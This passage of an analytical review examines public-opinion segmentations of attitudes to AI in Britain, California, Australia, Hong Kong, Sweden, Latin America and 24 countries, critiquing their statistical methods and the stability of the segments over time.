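**Pragmatic Sceptics** have the highest social grade, with 72% in the professional, managerial and administrative classes. They know AI from using it and don't like where it is going. Stone illustrates this outlook with a senior engineer from the later focus groups, who called AI "statistical pattern matching" and said that the word "intelligence" was marketing.

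**Alarmed Populists** are 58% women, and 44% are 55 or older. Almost all of them are concerned about AI, and hardly any trust the government to control it. Stone illustrates their outlook by quoting a retired man who called AI "a new God" that could destroy society.

The **Uncertain Middle** consists largely of people who say "don't know". Of its members, 24% are unsure whether they are excited or concerned, 30% are unsure about the pace of AI and 44% can't say who will benefit. The Disengaged in the Six Americas also stand out for answering "don't know".

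**Disengaged Traditionalists** make up a quarter of the country and are the oldest group, with 67% aged 55 or over and 48% retired. Few have used AI. Stone says they are the most likely to see it as irrelevant, but 83% are concerned about its future, a slightly higher share than among the Pragmatic Sceptics. "Disengaged" describes how little they use AI or think about it, so a campaigner would be wrong to take the name to mean "unworried".

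### What separates the sceptics from the traditionalists?

The Pragmatic Sceptics and the Disengaged Traditionalists are within two points of each other on four of the five subjects that Stone says the segmentation is based on: concern, excitement, trust and pace. They differ on the fifth, who will benefit, mainly because 33% of the Traditionalists are unsure, compared with 10% of the Sceptics.

A single question could have separated Sceptics from Traditionalists, who together make up 40% of the public, but the model probably used others too. The two groups differ most in experience, as 82% of Sceptics have used AI and 31% of Traditionalists have. If the indicators included use of AI or familiarity with it, the model partly sorted people by experience, which would explain why one worried group has a lot of experience and another has little. Stone's description doesn't settle this, because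 he lists the topics the questions covered but not the questions themselves.

The groups in the table could also be described more simply using two scales, one for worry and one for familiarity with AI. Concern ranges from 27% to 97% across the groups, and ranking them by excitement or by trust in the government gives almost exactly the reverse order. Experience of AI varies separately. On these scales, the Market Optimists would be "relaxed and experienced", the Pragmatic Sceptics "worried and experienced" and the Disengaged Traditionalists "worried and inexperienced". The scales would miss some differences, such as the Uncertain Middle's many "don't know" answers, but Stone doesn't report whether six classes fit the answers better.

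### Using AI does not settle what people think of it

Three of the British groups use AI at nearly the same rate but hold very different opinions of it. Between 81% and 83% of each group have used a tool such as ChatGPT, but 27% of Market Optimists are concerned, compared with 46% of Hopeful Regulators and 81% of Pragmatic Sceptics. Stone cites this as evidence against the "deficit model", the assumption that people fear a technology because they don't understand it. He is right that people can be familiar with AI and still worry about it, and most Pragmatic Sceptics would learn nothing new from a leaflet explaining what a chatbot does.

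He goes too far when he adds that knowing about AI may make people more worried. Most of his own figures are evidence against this. Among people who have used AI, 31% are excited about it, compared with 11% of those who haven't. Among university graduates, 63% are concerned, compared with 72% of non-graduates. Weighted by group size, concern averages 52% across the three groups with high AI use and 84% across the three with low use.

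None of this shows that using AI reassures people, because those who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Users have a better opinion of AI on average, but many are still worried, and other polls support this. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust. In California, DHM Research's *Californians are using AI at work but still doubt its payoff* found that both users and non-users backed new rules.

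The comparison between the three groups is also less striking than it looks, because the analysts used concern to build them. The survey does add evidence of heavy use at both ends. Stone describes the three groups as having the same "depth of experience", but the survey asked only whether people had *ever* used an AI program. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a recipe would have given the same answer as the machine-learning engineer in the focus groups who keeps an AI coding assistant open all day. The Market Optimists may use AI far more than the Sceptics do, in which case experience could do more to explain their opinions.

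Stone's other measure of familiarity is an "AI Literacy Index" from 0 to 100. On this index, 77% of Hopeful Regulators fall into the top two of five bands, followed by 58% of Pragmatic Sceptics and 49% of Market Optimists. According to the methodology section, the index averages people's answers to nine questions about how familiar they were with AI's concepts, risks and technologies, each on a five-point scale. The report nevertheless says that the index measures "demonstrated understanding" and that the questions tested people's grasp of AI. Unlike the American survey of 2020, these questions did not test what people knew.

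So the Pragmatic Sceptics *say* they understand AI, and they may be right, since they are well educated and most have used it. But the survey can't support Stone's explanation that they know what AI can do "and that is precisely why they worry". In California, where the index used eight similar items, TechEquity found that people who scored higher were calmer about the risks and more in favour of regulation.

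### Measured answers and estimated profiles

The British report describes each group's values, emotions, newspapers and trusted professions as well as its opinions. The opinions in the tables above come from respondents' answers, but much of the rest is estimated, as Stone explains in his methodology section.

The survey had no questionnaire on values, so Stone started from the European Social Survey, which has asked Britons since 2002 about ten basic values, including security, tradition and achievement. He used published correlations to estimate what people of each group's age, gender, education, class and politics would tend to value, then adjusted the estimates with answers from the AI survey. For example, he raised a group's scores for self-direction and achievement if it often described AI as a machine, and its score for care of nature if its members were moving to the Green Party.

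That last adjustment makes some uses of the profiles circular. A strategist who reads that a group cares about nature might conclude that this is why its members vote Green, but Stone assigned the group that value partly because they vote Green. Stone warns that demographic traits usually explain only 5 to 15% of the variation in values between individuals.

The survey had no question about whether people felt frustrated or overwhelmed, so these labels are based on combinations of other answers. A group counts as "frustrated" if its members want regulation but don't trust the government to deliver it, and as "overwhelmed" if they think AI is moving too fast and rate their own familiarity with it as low. A retired person who has never used AI and thinks it is moving too fast would fit the second definition even if they didn't feel overwhelmed.

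Stone used other surveys to predict which newspapers and broadcasters each group follows and which professions it trusts, a method he calls a bridge. The data on news came from the British regulator Ofcom, and the data on trust from the polling company Ipsos. He used each group's mix of voting intention, age, gender, location and social grade to predict its answers from those of similar people in these surveys.

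Stone tested the bridge on ten institutions that his own respondents had rated, comparing its predictions with their actual answers. The average error was about 10 percentage points, and the correlation between predicted and true figures was 0.72. If the bridge gives an estimate that 40% of a group trust some profession, the true figure could therefore easily be 30% or 50%. Such estimates are good enough to show which newspapers a group probably favours, but too rough for dividing an advertising budget between groups that differ by a few points. The published confidence intervals for the bridged estimates cover only sampling error, not the error of the bridge itself, so they understate the uncertainty.

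The bridge is also in tension with the argument for the segmentation. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a summary for general readers, says of age, income and location that "none of it tells you much" about people's views on AI. Yet the bridge depends on such traits, together with voting intention, being good predictors of each group's media habits. Both could be true, but if Pragmatic Sceptics follow different news from other people of the same age, class and politics, the bridge can't detect it, and a campaign would want a segmentation to reveal that kind of difference.

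Some of the media figures, including those for social platforms, seem to come directly from respondents. Reddit reaches 32% of Pragmatic Sceptics, and TikTok reaches 39% of Hopeful Regulators. Stone calls Disengaged Traditionalists "overwhelmingly Facebook-dependent", but Facebook reaches 67% of them and 72% of another group.

The quotations come from five online focus groups with 48 people in April 2026. Four groups each matched one segment: the Alarmed Populists, the Uncertain Middle, the Hopeful Regulators and the Pragmatic Sceptics. The fifth consisted of women thinking of leaving the Labour Party. The Market Optimists and the Disengaged Traditionalists, together about 40% of the public, had no focus group. The report and the summary still quote speakers as members of these two segments, and Stone doesn't explain how he assigned them.

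### Missing figures, and a claim to be first

Stone calls the six groups "statistically robust". He says the analysts chose the model by "BIC and interpretability", but gives no BIC values and doesn't say how many classes they tried. Without these, readers can't tell whether six classes were clearly better than five or seven, or whether the analysts stopped at six because the groups made sense.

The report also gives no entropy or classification error. These would be particularly useful for the Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists, two groups with such similar attitudes that the model might often put people in the wrong one. It does not mention random starting points, a test of local independence or a check on a second half of the sample. Omissions like these are common even in academic journals, as Sorgente and colleagues showed, but academic papers usually list their indicators.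 For California, Diffusion used k-means, which produces no BIC, and it gives no other measure of how well separated the clusters are.

Diffusion wrote a short questionnaire for assigning people to the groups, which it used to recruit focus group participants. It chose the questions that best predicted which group a person belonged to, but the report doesn't reproduce the questionnaire. *The Californian AI Compass*, Diffusion's web page for the project, offers "opportunities to use the segmentation model in your own work" as part of a tailored briefing.

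The same page wrongly describes the Californian study as the first to apply attitudinal segmentation to public attitudes to AI. Bao and colleagues published their five classes in 2022, from a national American survey carried out five years before Diffusion's. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of the British report, claims more narrowly that this was the first time the methodology "has been used to understand AI attitudes at a national population level". That may well be true if "the methodology" means Diffusion's own. It is not true of attitudinal segmentation in general, because the American study came first and Seismic had surveyed Britain and four other countries six months earlier.

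## Segments in Australia, Hong Kong and Latin America

The American and British studies both roughly divide people into those who like AI, those who fear it, and those who are torn or have hardly thought about it. Researchers in other countries mostly find something similar. But they asked different kinds of people different questions, so the sizes of their groups are weak evidence of which country is more hostile to AI. Two international studies instead grouped people by their general outlook, without regard to AI, and found that the groups barely differed in their views of it.

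### A planned segmentation in Australia

The Minderoo Foundation, which supported the British survey by Diffusion, planned to segment Australians too. The foundation's *AI* (2025) describes six online focus groups held partly to help develop a "quantitative segmentation". For the foundation's Safe AI campaign, the polling firm Talbot Mills Research then surveyed 2,004 adults in August 2025 and another 2,010 between 20 and 28 January 2026.

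Minderoo doesn't seem to have published the segmentation. The reports on both surveys divide respondents by traits such as age, gender and use of AI, but not by attitude. SafeAI's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (July 2026) summarises six pieces of research for the campaign, and none is a segmentation. The closest is the recruitment for the focus groups, which sought a mix of people who were positive, cautious or concerned about AI. The three groups were assumed in advance, so the recruitment isn't evidence that they exist.

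There are therefore no Australian segments to follow between the two surveys, only national totals. SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) compares them:

| | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is moving too fast | 64% | 63% |
| Risks of AI outweigh benefits | 46% | 46% |
| Benefits of AI outweigh risks | 35% | 33% |
| AI is a very or moderately important issue | 69% | 68% |
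| Prefer strict rules | 28% | 36% |
| Prefer a balance of rules and innovation | 61% | 53% |
| Prefer minimal rules | 4% | 5% |

In *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, Calabrese confirms that Minderoo commissioned the research. Calabrese also writes that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the figure is 46%, which is the largest share and not a majority.

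Support for strict rules rose by eight points, which is odd because opinions of AI itself hardly changed. The rise is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the order of the questions might explain part of it. The August survey asked about strict, balanced and minimal rules twice. Support for strict rules was 28% the first time and 35% the second, after respondents had heard more about AI. That seven-point increase within one survey is almost as large as the increase over five months. If the January questionnaire raised more worries before this question, that alone could have raised the figure.

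Segments would have helped to show whose views changed. People who were already worried may have hardened their views, or relaxed people may have become worried while others calmed down. The share who chose balanced rules fell from 68% to 56% among people under 30, but only from 49% to 47% among those aged 60 or over. Young Australians, who had been more relaxed, seem to have moved towards the views of older Australians.

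One of the August questions would have been a poor indicator for a segmentation because it had no suitable answer for people who like AI and want strong rules, like the Hopeful Regulators in California. Respondents had to choose between saying that AI is a serious risk and needs heavy regulation (59%) and saying that AI is useful and regulation would only stifle its benefits (31%).

Both surveys matched the Australian population by age, gender and region, but people who answer online surveys may use AI more than other Australians do. In August, 54% of AI users thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of non-users, so a sample with too many users would understate how many Australians hold this view.

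### Seven groups for business

The consulting firm EY published *The seven faces of AI sentiment in Australia* (2024), a segmentation for organisations that want to introduce AI. It used an online panel of 1,016 adults, with quotas for age, gender and location. The indicators were 18 statements on customer service, society and the environment, social relationships with AI, automation at work, and data privacy.

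The largest group, the Resistance Fighters, made up 28% of the sample, and only 2% of them were excited about the future of AI. They resemble the Alarmed Populists in California and Britain, at least in their lack of enthusiasm. Most Cautious Optimists (88%), Tech Champions (83%) and AI Socialites (76%) were excited. The share was between 21% and 26% in each of the other three groups, the AI Realists, Passive Bystanders and Worried Critics.

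EY's latent class model scored best on BIC with eleven classes, but the analysts judged that four of them overlapped too much with others and merged them, leaving seven. Fitting a model with seven classes from the start might have produced different boundaries. Entropy hardly changed after the merging (from 0.874 to 0.879), so it gives no strong reason to prefer the merged version.

The AI Socialites show how much the choice of questions affects which groups a survey finds. EY asked whether people would enjoy an AI companion and whether talking to AI could improve social skills, and it found a group who like the idea. Neither Diffusion nor Rafe and colleagues include such questions among the indicators they describe, and neither found such a group. EY's five topics did not include loss of control, although 60% of its respondents said elsewhere in the survey that AI becoming uncontrollable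 was a large or major concern.

EY later used six "personas" in *How a license to lead can transform human potential* (2025), which draws on an international survey of more than 15,000 people. Cautious Optimists, Tech Champions and Passive Bystanders kept their names, while "unworried socialites", "hesitant mainstreamers" and "AI rejectors" replaced the other four groups. The wider range of countries may explain the change, but the new groups don't show whether Australia's Resistance Fighters have grown or shrunk in number. EY's *From adoption to autonomy* (2026) instead tracks a national average on an index of comfort, excitement and perceived impact from 0 to 100. Australia scored 51 in 2024, 54 in January 2025 and 52 in March 2026. The average could stay this steady even if Australians were becoming more polarised about AI.

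### The undecided in Hong Kong

*Perils, power and promises* (Shum and Lau, 2024) surveyed 740 smartphone users in Hong Kong, aged 45 to 78, in June 2023. Respondents answered an existing questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, and a factor analysis of their answers gave three factors: the perils of AI, its power and its promises. A latent profile analysis then grouped respondents by their scores on these factors.

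| Profile | Share | Perils | Power | Promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enthusiasts | 18.4% | low | high | high |
| Indecisive | 69.3% | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Skeptics | 12.3% | high | low | low |

Shum and Lau conclude that most middle-aged and older people in Hong Kong are ambivalent, because they appreciate what AI can do and also see the dangers. Their moderate scores could also mean that many of them had no opinion and chose answers near the middle, a problem that also affects the "ambiguous" class in Bao and colleagues' American survey. The American ambivalents rated both risks and benefits high, which no profile in Hong Kong did.

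A single scale from "for" to "against" would describe these three profiles about as well, because the profiles that are keener on AI's promises also see more power and less peril. Enthusiasts were also the most likely to be men, to have high socio-economic status and to be good with mobile devices, followed by the Indecisive and then the Skeptics.

The sample doesn't represent Hong Kong, and Shum and Lau don't claim it does. It leaves out everyone under 45, as well as older people without smartphones, who are probably the least comfortable with new technology. The true share of sceptics among older residents may therefore be higher than 12%.

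### Sweden, where the survey asked about superintelligence

A Swedish study comes closer to a cross-section of a country. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024 and sent a paper questionnaire to those who hadn't answered online. They received 1,026 responses (25%). People interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply.

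The five indicators were yes/no questions about whether AI would cause certain large changes. The table gives the share of each class that expected each change.

| AI will lead to... | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Skeptics (11.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
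| serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| superintelligent machines beyond human control | 11% | 65% | about 11% |

(The last figure for the Skeptics is worked out from the national total of 34%.)

Hong Kong's Skeptics think AI is dangerous, whereas most of Sweden's doubt that it will change much, for good or ill. The Swedish Skeptics are closest to the indifferent class that Bao and colleagues found in the United States. The Hong Kong and Swedish groups are similar in size (12% and 11%), so a reader who compared them by name would wrongly conclude that the two studies agreed.

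Few other segmentations use loss of control as an indicator. About four fifths of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were in the ambivalent class, whose members mostly expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy too. This mildly supports Seismic's plan to campaign on everyday harms, since such a campaign would reach largely the same people. But five yes/no questions could easily have missed a small group that fears only catastrophe. Most of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence also thought it was distant, as fewer than 10% of respondents expected such machines within ten years.

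BIC favoured three classes, while AIC, a similar score with a lighter penalty for complexity, favoured four. Fors Connolly and colleagues report that the four-class model failed a test of fit that the three-class model passed. This can't be right, because AIC would favour a fourth class only if it improved the fit considerably. Three classes is still a defensible choice on BIC alone.

Education separated the Swedish classes better than any other trait. People with some education beyond secondary school were more likely than others to be optimists, with 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics and 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Swedish men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic, whereas in California, Britain and Hong Kong the enthusiasts were disproportionately men.

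### Latin America: grouping people first, asking about AI afterwards

All these studies sort people by what they think of AI, then look at who is in each group, so the groups are bound to differ in their attitudes to AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Will AI Take My Job?*, instead built classes from background, economic outlook, political views and trust in institutions, then compared the classes' fear of losing jobs to AI and robots. Because this design allows the classes to have the same fears, any difference between them is a real finding.

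The data came from four waves of Latinobarómetro, a regular Latin American opinion survey, and covered 48,403 people in 16 countries. BIC kept falling up to the maximum of ten classes, but the analysts chose four because larger models were harder to interpret. *Optimistic Institutionalists* trust the government and courts and expect the economy to improve. *Disillusioned Pessimists* trust almost nobody and expect the economy to get worse. *Moderate Progressives* are younger and better educated, with moderate trust in institutions. *Distrustful Urbanites* live in big cities and support democracy but dislike how it works.

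The next table combines those who agreed and those who strongly agreed that AI or robots would take jobs. Rounding could shift a figure by a point.

| Class | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic Institutionalists | 76% | 83% | 42% | 45% |
| Disillusioned Pessimists | 74% | 85% | 48% | 48% |
| Moderate Progressives | 76% | 84% | 45% | 49% |
| Distrustful Urbanites | 79% | 84% | 47% | 48% |

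The drop after 2018 is weak evidence that opinion shifted, because the question changed. It was about jobs in general in 2017, the respondent's job or a relative's in 2018, and the respondent's own job within ten years in 2020 and 2023. The classes can therefore be compared only within a single year, where they never differ by more than six points.

Cremaschi and colleagues call these differences "subtle but robust" and write that the Disillusioned Pessimists consistently fear AI most. The table doesn't support that, since the Pessimists had the lowest total in 2017 and did not have the highest in 2023. They chose "strongly agree" more than any other class in three of the four years. But they also chose "strongly disagree" more than any other class in every year when anyone gave that answer, so they may prefer strong answers. The differences are statistically significant mainly because the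 sample has about 12,000 people a year, which can make even a gap of two or three points significant.

Cremaschi and colleagues measured how much knowing one thing about a person reduces uncertainty about their fear of AI. In every year, knowing the person's country reduced it at least six times as much as knowing their education, the trait the researchers emphasise. A single set of Latin American segments would hide most of the variation between countries. Latinobarómetro surveys national populations, but the researchers dropped everyone with a missing answer, including people who wouldn't place themselves on the political left or right, and these people may well differ from the rest.

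### The same test in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, applied the same design to provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, including Japan, Indonesia, Nigeria and Peru. They built eleven profiles from 243 variables on values and social position, then compared how many people in each profile thought AI was good for humanity. They chose this design because profiles built from answers about AI, like Shum and Lau's, can't show whether wider values divide people into enthusiasts and sceptics.

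The answer ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% of those with an opinion. That sounds like a noticeable gap, but it leaves nearly all the disagreement inside the profiles. Even if half the respondents had been in the least favourable profile and half in the most favourable, the profiles would have accounted for at most

$$\frac{(0.622-0.491)^2/4}{0.622\times 0.378}\approx 1.8\%$$

of the variation in opinion. The profiles themselves were also unsteady. When Flanders and Nungsari repeated the clustering with different settings, its agreement with the main result was between 0.43 and 0.68, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

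In every country, the belief that science and technology make the world better was among the leading predictors of a favourable opinion of AI. A campaign would probably learn more about someone by asking about that belief than by finding out which of the eleven profiles they belonged to.

The Latin American and World Values results are consistent with those of Rafe and colleagues, who started from Americans' AI segments and found that demographic and political traits hardly predicted them. A campaign therefore can't assume that the angriest or most distrustful group in an existing voter segmentation will also be the most worried about AI, and has to ask people about AI directly. That could change, since Flanders and Nungsari cite research suggesting that opinions on an issue line up with people's wider views once parties and leaders take sides on it.

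About one in nine respondents in the World Values data said they had never heard of AI, a group that barely appears in the American and British segmentations. The samples come from national surveys, but Flanders and Nungsari warn that the 24 countries together don't represent the world.

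## Whether the segments are stable

A campaign that writes messages for one segment needs that segment to exist outside the survey that found it, and to last until the messages go out. "Stable" can mean four separate things here:

- researchers who put the same questions to a new sample find the same groups
- researchers who use other questions, or another statistical method, find them too
- the groups are still there in a later year
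- the people in a group stay in it

A segmentation can be stable in one of these ways but not others. For example, a group might make up 20% of the public for ten years while most of its members leave and are replaced. For attitudes to AI, there is some evidence on whether the same segments appear in new samples and with new questions, little on whether they appear in later years, and almost none on whether individuals stay in the same segment.

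### The same questions, new people

The simplest test is to survey a second sample from the same population with the same questions and see whether the same classes appear. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI segmentation. Researchers have instead compared different kinds of people.

Rafe and colleagues fitted their four classes separately to Republicans and Democrats. They compared the results using a congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when two profiles have the same shape, and set the threshold for passing at 0.85. The main figure was 0.96, but the lowest was 0.79. They recorded the check as passed even though at least one comparison fell below the threshold.

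Two surveys on AI and the economy come closer to a replication. *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) used latent class analysis to sort 6,000 Americans and Canadians, surveyed in November 2023, into four types. These included Complementers, who think AI will help workers do their jobs, and Substituters, who think it will replace them. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* applied the same method to 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents. It found the same contrast, with politicians leaning towards the Complementer view and citizens towards the Substituter view. This is encouraging, but the 2023 survey asked people directly whether AI would complement or replace workers, so groups were likely to form on either side of that question.

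### Other questions, other groups

The number of groups ranges from three to the twenty that Seismic's model produced. For example, YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?*, based on research in 2023 and 2024, divides Americans into three groups: AI optimists (37%), AI abstainers (34%) and the "AI ignorant" (29%). The table compares the ends of the range in seven studies.

| Study | Place and year of survey | Groups | Most favourable group | Most worried group |
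| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bao and colleagues | United States, 2020 | 5 | Tepid, 24% | Negative, 33% |
| Shum and Lau | Hong Kong, 2023 | 3 | Enthusiasts, 18% | Skeptics, 12% |
| YouGov | United States, 2023–24 | 3 | Optimists, 37% | no clear equivalent |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Sweden, 2024 | 3 | Optimists, 47% | Ambivalents, 42% |
| Rafe and colleagues | United States, 2024 | 4 | AI Ambivalent, 11% | Extreme Alarm, 29% |
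| Diffusion | California, 2025 | 5 | Market Optimists, 14% | Alarmed Populists, 19% |
| Stone | Britain, 2025 | 6 | Market Optimists, 16% | Alarmed Populists, 20% |

Nationality can't explain most of this variation. In the three national American studies, the most favourable group was 24%, 37% and 11%, and the last two surveys took place within about a year of each other. YouGov sorted people by their understanding and use of AI as well as their attitudes, so its optimistic group may reflect use of AI more than excitement about it. In August 2024, only 11% of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned.

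Rafe and colleagues' four classes still appeared when any one of the nine questions was dropped, but the share of the public in a class changed by as much as 8.5 percentage points. That is about five times the largest margin of error they publish for the class sizes, 1.6 points, which covers only sampling error.

The two American latent class studies, from 2020 and 2024, are a poor basis for measuring how attitudes changed. Rafe and colleagues come close to using them that way. They write that their newer data capture shifts in attitudes since 2020, and that their Moderate Skeptics and Extreme Alarm classes would both fall within Bao and colleagues' "negative" class. But their Concerned Pragmatists worry more than the Moderate Skeptics, so they would belong there too. The negative class would then have grown from 33% of Americans to 89% in four and a half years, which is implausible.

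Opinion did turn against AI in those years, but not by that much. The better explanation is that only the 2020 questions covered particular benefits. Many people who worry a lot about AI also expect large benefits from it. In the surveys behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research and 69% expected it to be bad for privacy. Someone with both views would probably have counted as ambivalent in 2020 and as a Concerned Pragmatist in 2024 without changing either view.

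### One name for different people

The California and British surveys are the most comparable, because the same firm ran both and used the same segment names. The next table shows both sets of results, with Britain's Uncertain Middle and Disengaged Traditionalists merged to match California's single disengaged group.

| Group | Share: California / Britain | More concerned than excited | Have used a chatbot or other AI tool |
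| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | 14% / 16% | 18% / 27% | 87% / 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% / 13% | about 20% / 46% | about 90% / 83% |
| Disengaged | 30% / 35% | 63% / 76% | 59% / 35% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% / 16% | 75% / 81% | 58% / 82% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% / 20% | 96% / 97% | 41% / 52% |

The Alarmed Populists match well. They make up almost the same share in both places, nearly all of them are concerned, and most are women and older than average. But a group at the end of a scale is the easiest to find again, because any method that divides people by worry will put the most worried together.

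The Californian and British groups called Pragmatic Skeptics are alike in size and level of worry but have little else in common. In California they are young and mostly without degrees, and 58% have used a chatbot. In Britain they are the most educated of the six groups, and 82% have used AI. A leaflet written for British readers who know AI well and dislike where it is going would confuse many people in the Californian group.

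The last column shows that experience of AI separates Pragmatic Sceptics from the disengaged in Britain but not in California. British Pragmatic Sceptics are more than twice as likely as the disengaged to have used AI, while in California the two groups are about level, at 58% and 59%.

The population, the date, the clustering method and perhaps the questions all changed at once, and any of them could have caused this. Diffusion could narrow down the cause by fitting one model to both sets of data, using only the shared questions, and checking whether the fit gets much worse when the model requires each group to give the same answers in both places.

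Even within one project, the same segment name can be given different meanings. Magistro describes the Skeptics in the 2023 survey as highly doubtful of AI's promised impacts. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, which summarises the same research, describes them as people "who lack decisive views". A campaigner would treat doubters very differently from undecided people.

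### How fast opinions move

The Six Americas segmentation used one classification rule for sixteen years, and no AI segmentation has a comparable record. EY changed its groups between reports. Cremaschi and colleagues had four waves of data, but they didn't build their classes from opinions of AI.

Pew's surveys can't fill the gap, because Pew changes many of its questions between surveys. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) looked for AI questions that recurred in four Pew surveys between 2021 and 2024. Only two of nine topics appeared in three of the surveys, and six of the eight questions that the paper's model needed did not recur often enough. Pollsters have good reasons to change their questions, because AI is changing fast. When the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) repeated a British survey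 from 2022–23, it added general-purpose language models and mental health chatbots, which had come out since the first round.

National totals are therefore the main evidence about later years, but they need careful reading. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning* gives the average answer to Pew's question on excitement and concern as 2.27 for both November 2021 and August 2024, although the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% to 51%. The averages fit Pew's percentages only if "more excited" counted as 1, "more concerned" as 2 and "equally" as 3. With that numbering, moving from "excited" to "concerned" raises the average, while moving from "equally" to "concerned" lowers it. About seven percent of the public made each move, so the effects cancelled out. With "equally" in the middle, the average would have risen from 2.19 to 2.40.

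Pew's more recent surveys show rising familiarity. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of Americans thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day in February 2026, up from 31% in June 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share who used ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44%, although Pew changed the wording. In February, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be good.

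The same surveys show that a steady national total can hide changes within each party. In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. There was no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence (65% against 53%). Lack of confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by only five points nationally, but it fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

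Annenberg surveyed Americans in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Over those four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Opposition rose among Democrats, Republicans and independents and in every age group. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, which is well within the margin of error. A segmentation would therefore have detected a shift in opinion if its indicators included data centres, but not if they covered only general outlook.

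The two Wisconsin surveys are harder to compare. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for a report with the same title as the one on the 2020 survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 49% thought AI mostly or very risky for society and 26% thought it mostly or very beneficial. The report has none of the ten questions that produced the five classes of 2020, so it can't be used to check whether those classes still exist. The size of any ambivalent group is also unclear, because anywhere from none to 26% of respondents could have given both answers.

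One lasting pattern is that graduates were clearly more favourable to AI than people with no education beyond high school. In 2020, 58% of graduates and 35% of the less educated group supported the use of AI. In 2025, 55% and 35% supported federal funding for AI research. These are different questions, so the close match between the figures is partly luck.

Surveys can also disagree so much that a trend between them would be meaningless. In July 2025 the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025) found that half of Americans thought AI's impact was positive, with negative views up from 22% to 28% since late 2024. Seven months later Pew's figure for positive views was 16%. Enthusiasm probably didn't collapse in between. South Carolina used volunteers from an online panel, and 31% of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative". The rise within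 the South Carolina series is better evidence than any comparison between it and Pew. (The tracker also has a chapter on "two relevant segments of public", but the chart in it sorts institutions by who trusts them, and doesn't sort people.)

### How a trend changes the segments

If the boundaries between segments stay fixed and people become more worried, the worried segments grow, as the Alarmed did in Yale's climate surveys. A trend in opinion can also remove the boundaries, because latent class analysis finds groups only where answers to different questions are correlated.

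In a model with two classes, A and B, take two yes/no questions. Let π be the size of class A, and let ρ be the probability of a "yes" in each class. The share of people who say yes to both then exceeds what unrelated answers would give by

$$\pi(1-\pi)(\rho_{A1}-\rho_{B1})(\rho_{A2}-\rho_{B2})$$

In the invented survey from the start, class A is 30% of the public, and the classes differ by 0.6 on jobs and 0.4 on falsehoods. The excess is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about five percentage points, which a survey of a few thousand people would easily detect. If a wave of layoffs then raises class B's worry about jobs from 0.3 to 0.8, national worry about jobs rises from 48% to 83%. The classes now differ by only 0.1 on jobs, so the excess drops to 0.8 points. With few other questions to distinguish the classes, an analyst who started afresh might find only one.

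Something similar could happen to Britain's Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists, who hold almost the same opinions and differ mainly in whether they have used AI. In the United States, 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024, and 49% said they used one in February 2026. If British non-users also take up chatbots, a new analysis might merge the two groups into one covering 40% of the country. Readers might then mistake wider chatbot use for a large shift in opinion.

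Trends can also create segments. In 2024, party affiliation barely predicted which of Rafe and colleagues' classes a person belonged to. The partisan gap over AI companies that Pew found in 2026 didn't exist then. If such gaps keep widening, a new set of classes might divide along party lines.

People can also become less interested in AI without becoming more or less favourable to it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and scored their positive and negative attitudes to AI separately, from 1 to 5. Positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and negative ones from 3.45 to 3.17, while dependence on AI rose. The difference between the two scores barely changed, so a single scale from "for" to "against" would not have shown the shift. In Bao and colleagues' terms, these people moved slightly from ambivalent towards indifferent. The sample is far too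 small and particular to show that the public is doing the same.

### Following the same people

None of these polls shows whether individuals stay in their segments. Annenberg's comes closest, because 1,241 people took part in both waves. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for data centres and 0.66 for how often they used AI.

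A correlation of 0.64 leaves room for a lot of movement. If two sets of scores follow bell curves with correlation r, and an analyst divides people at the midpoint each time, the share who change sides is

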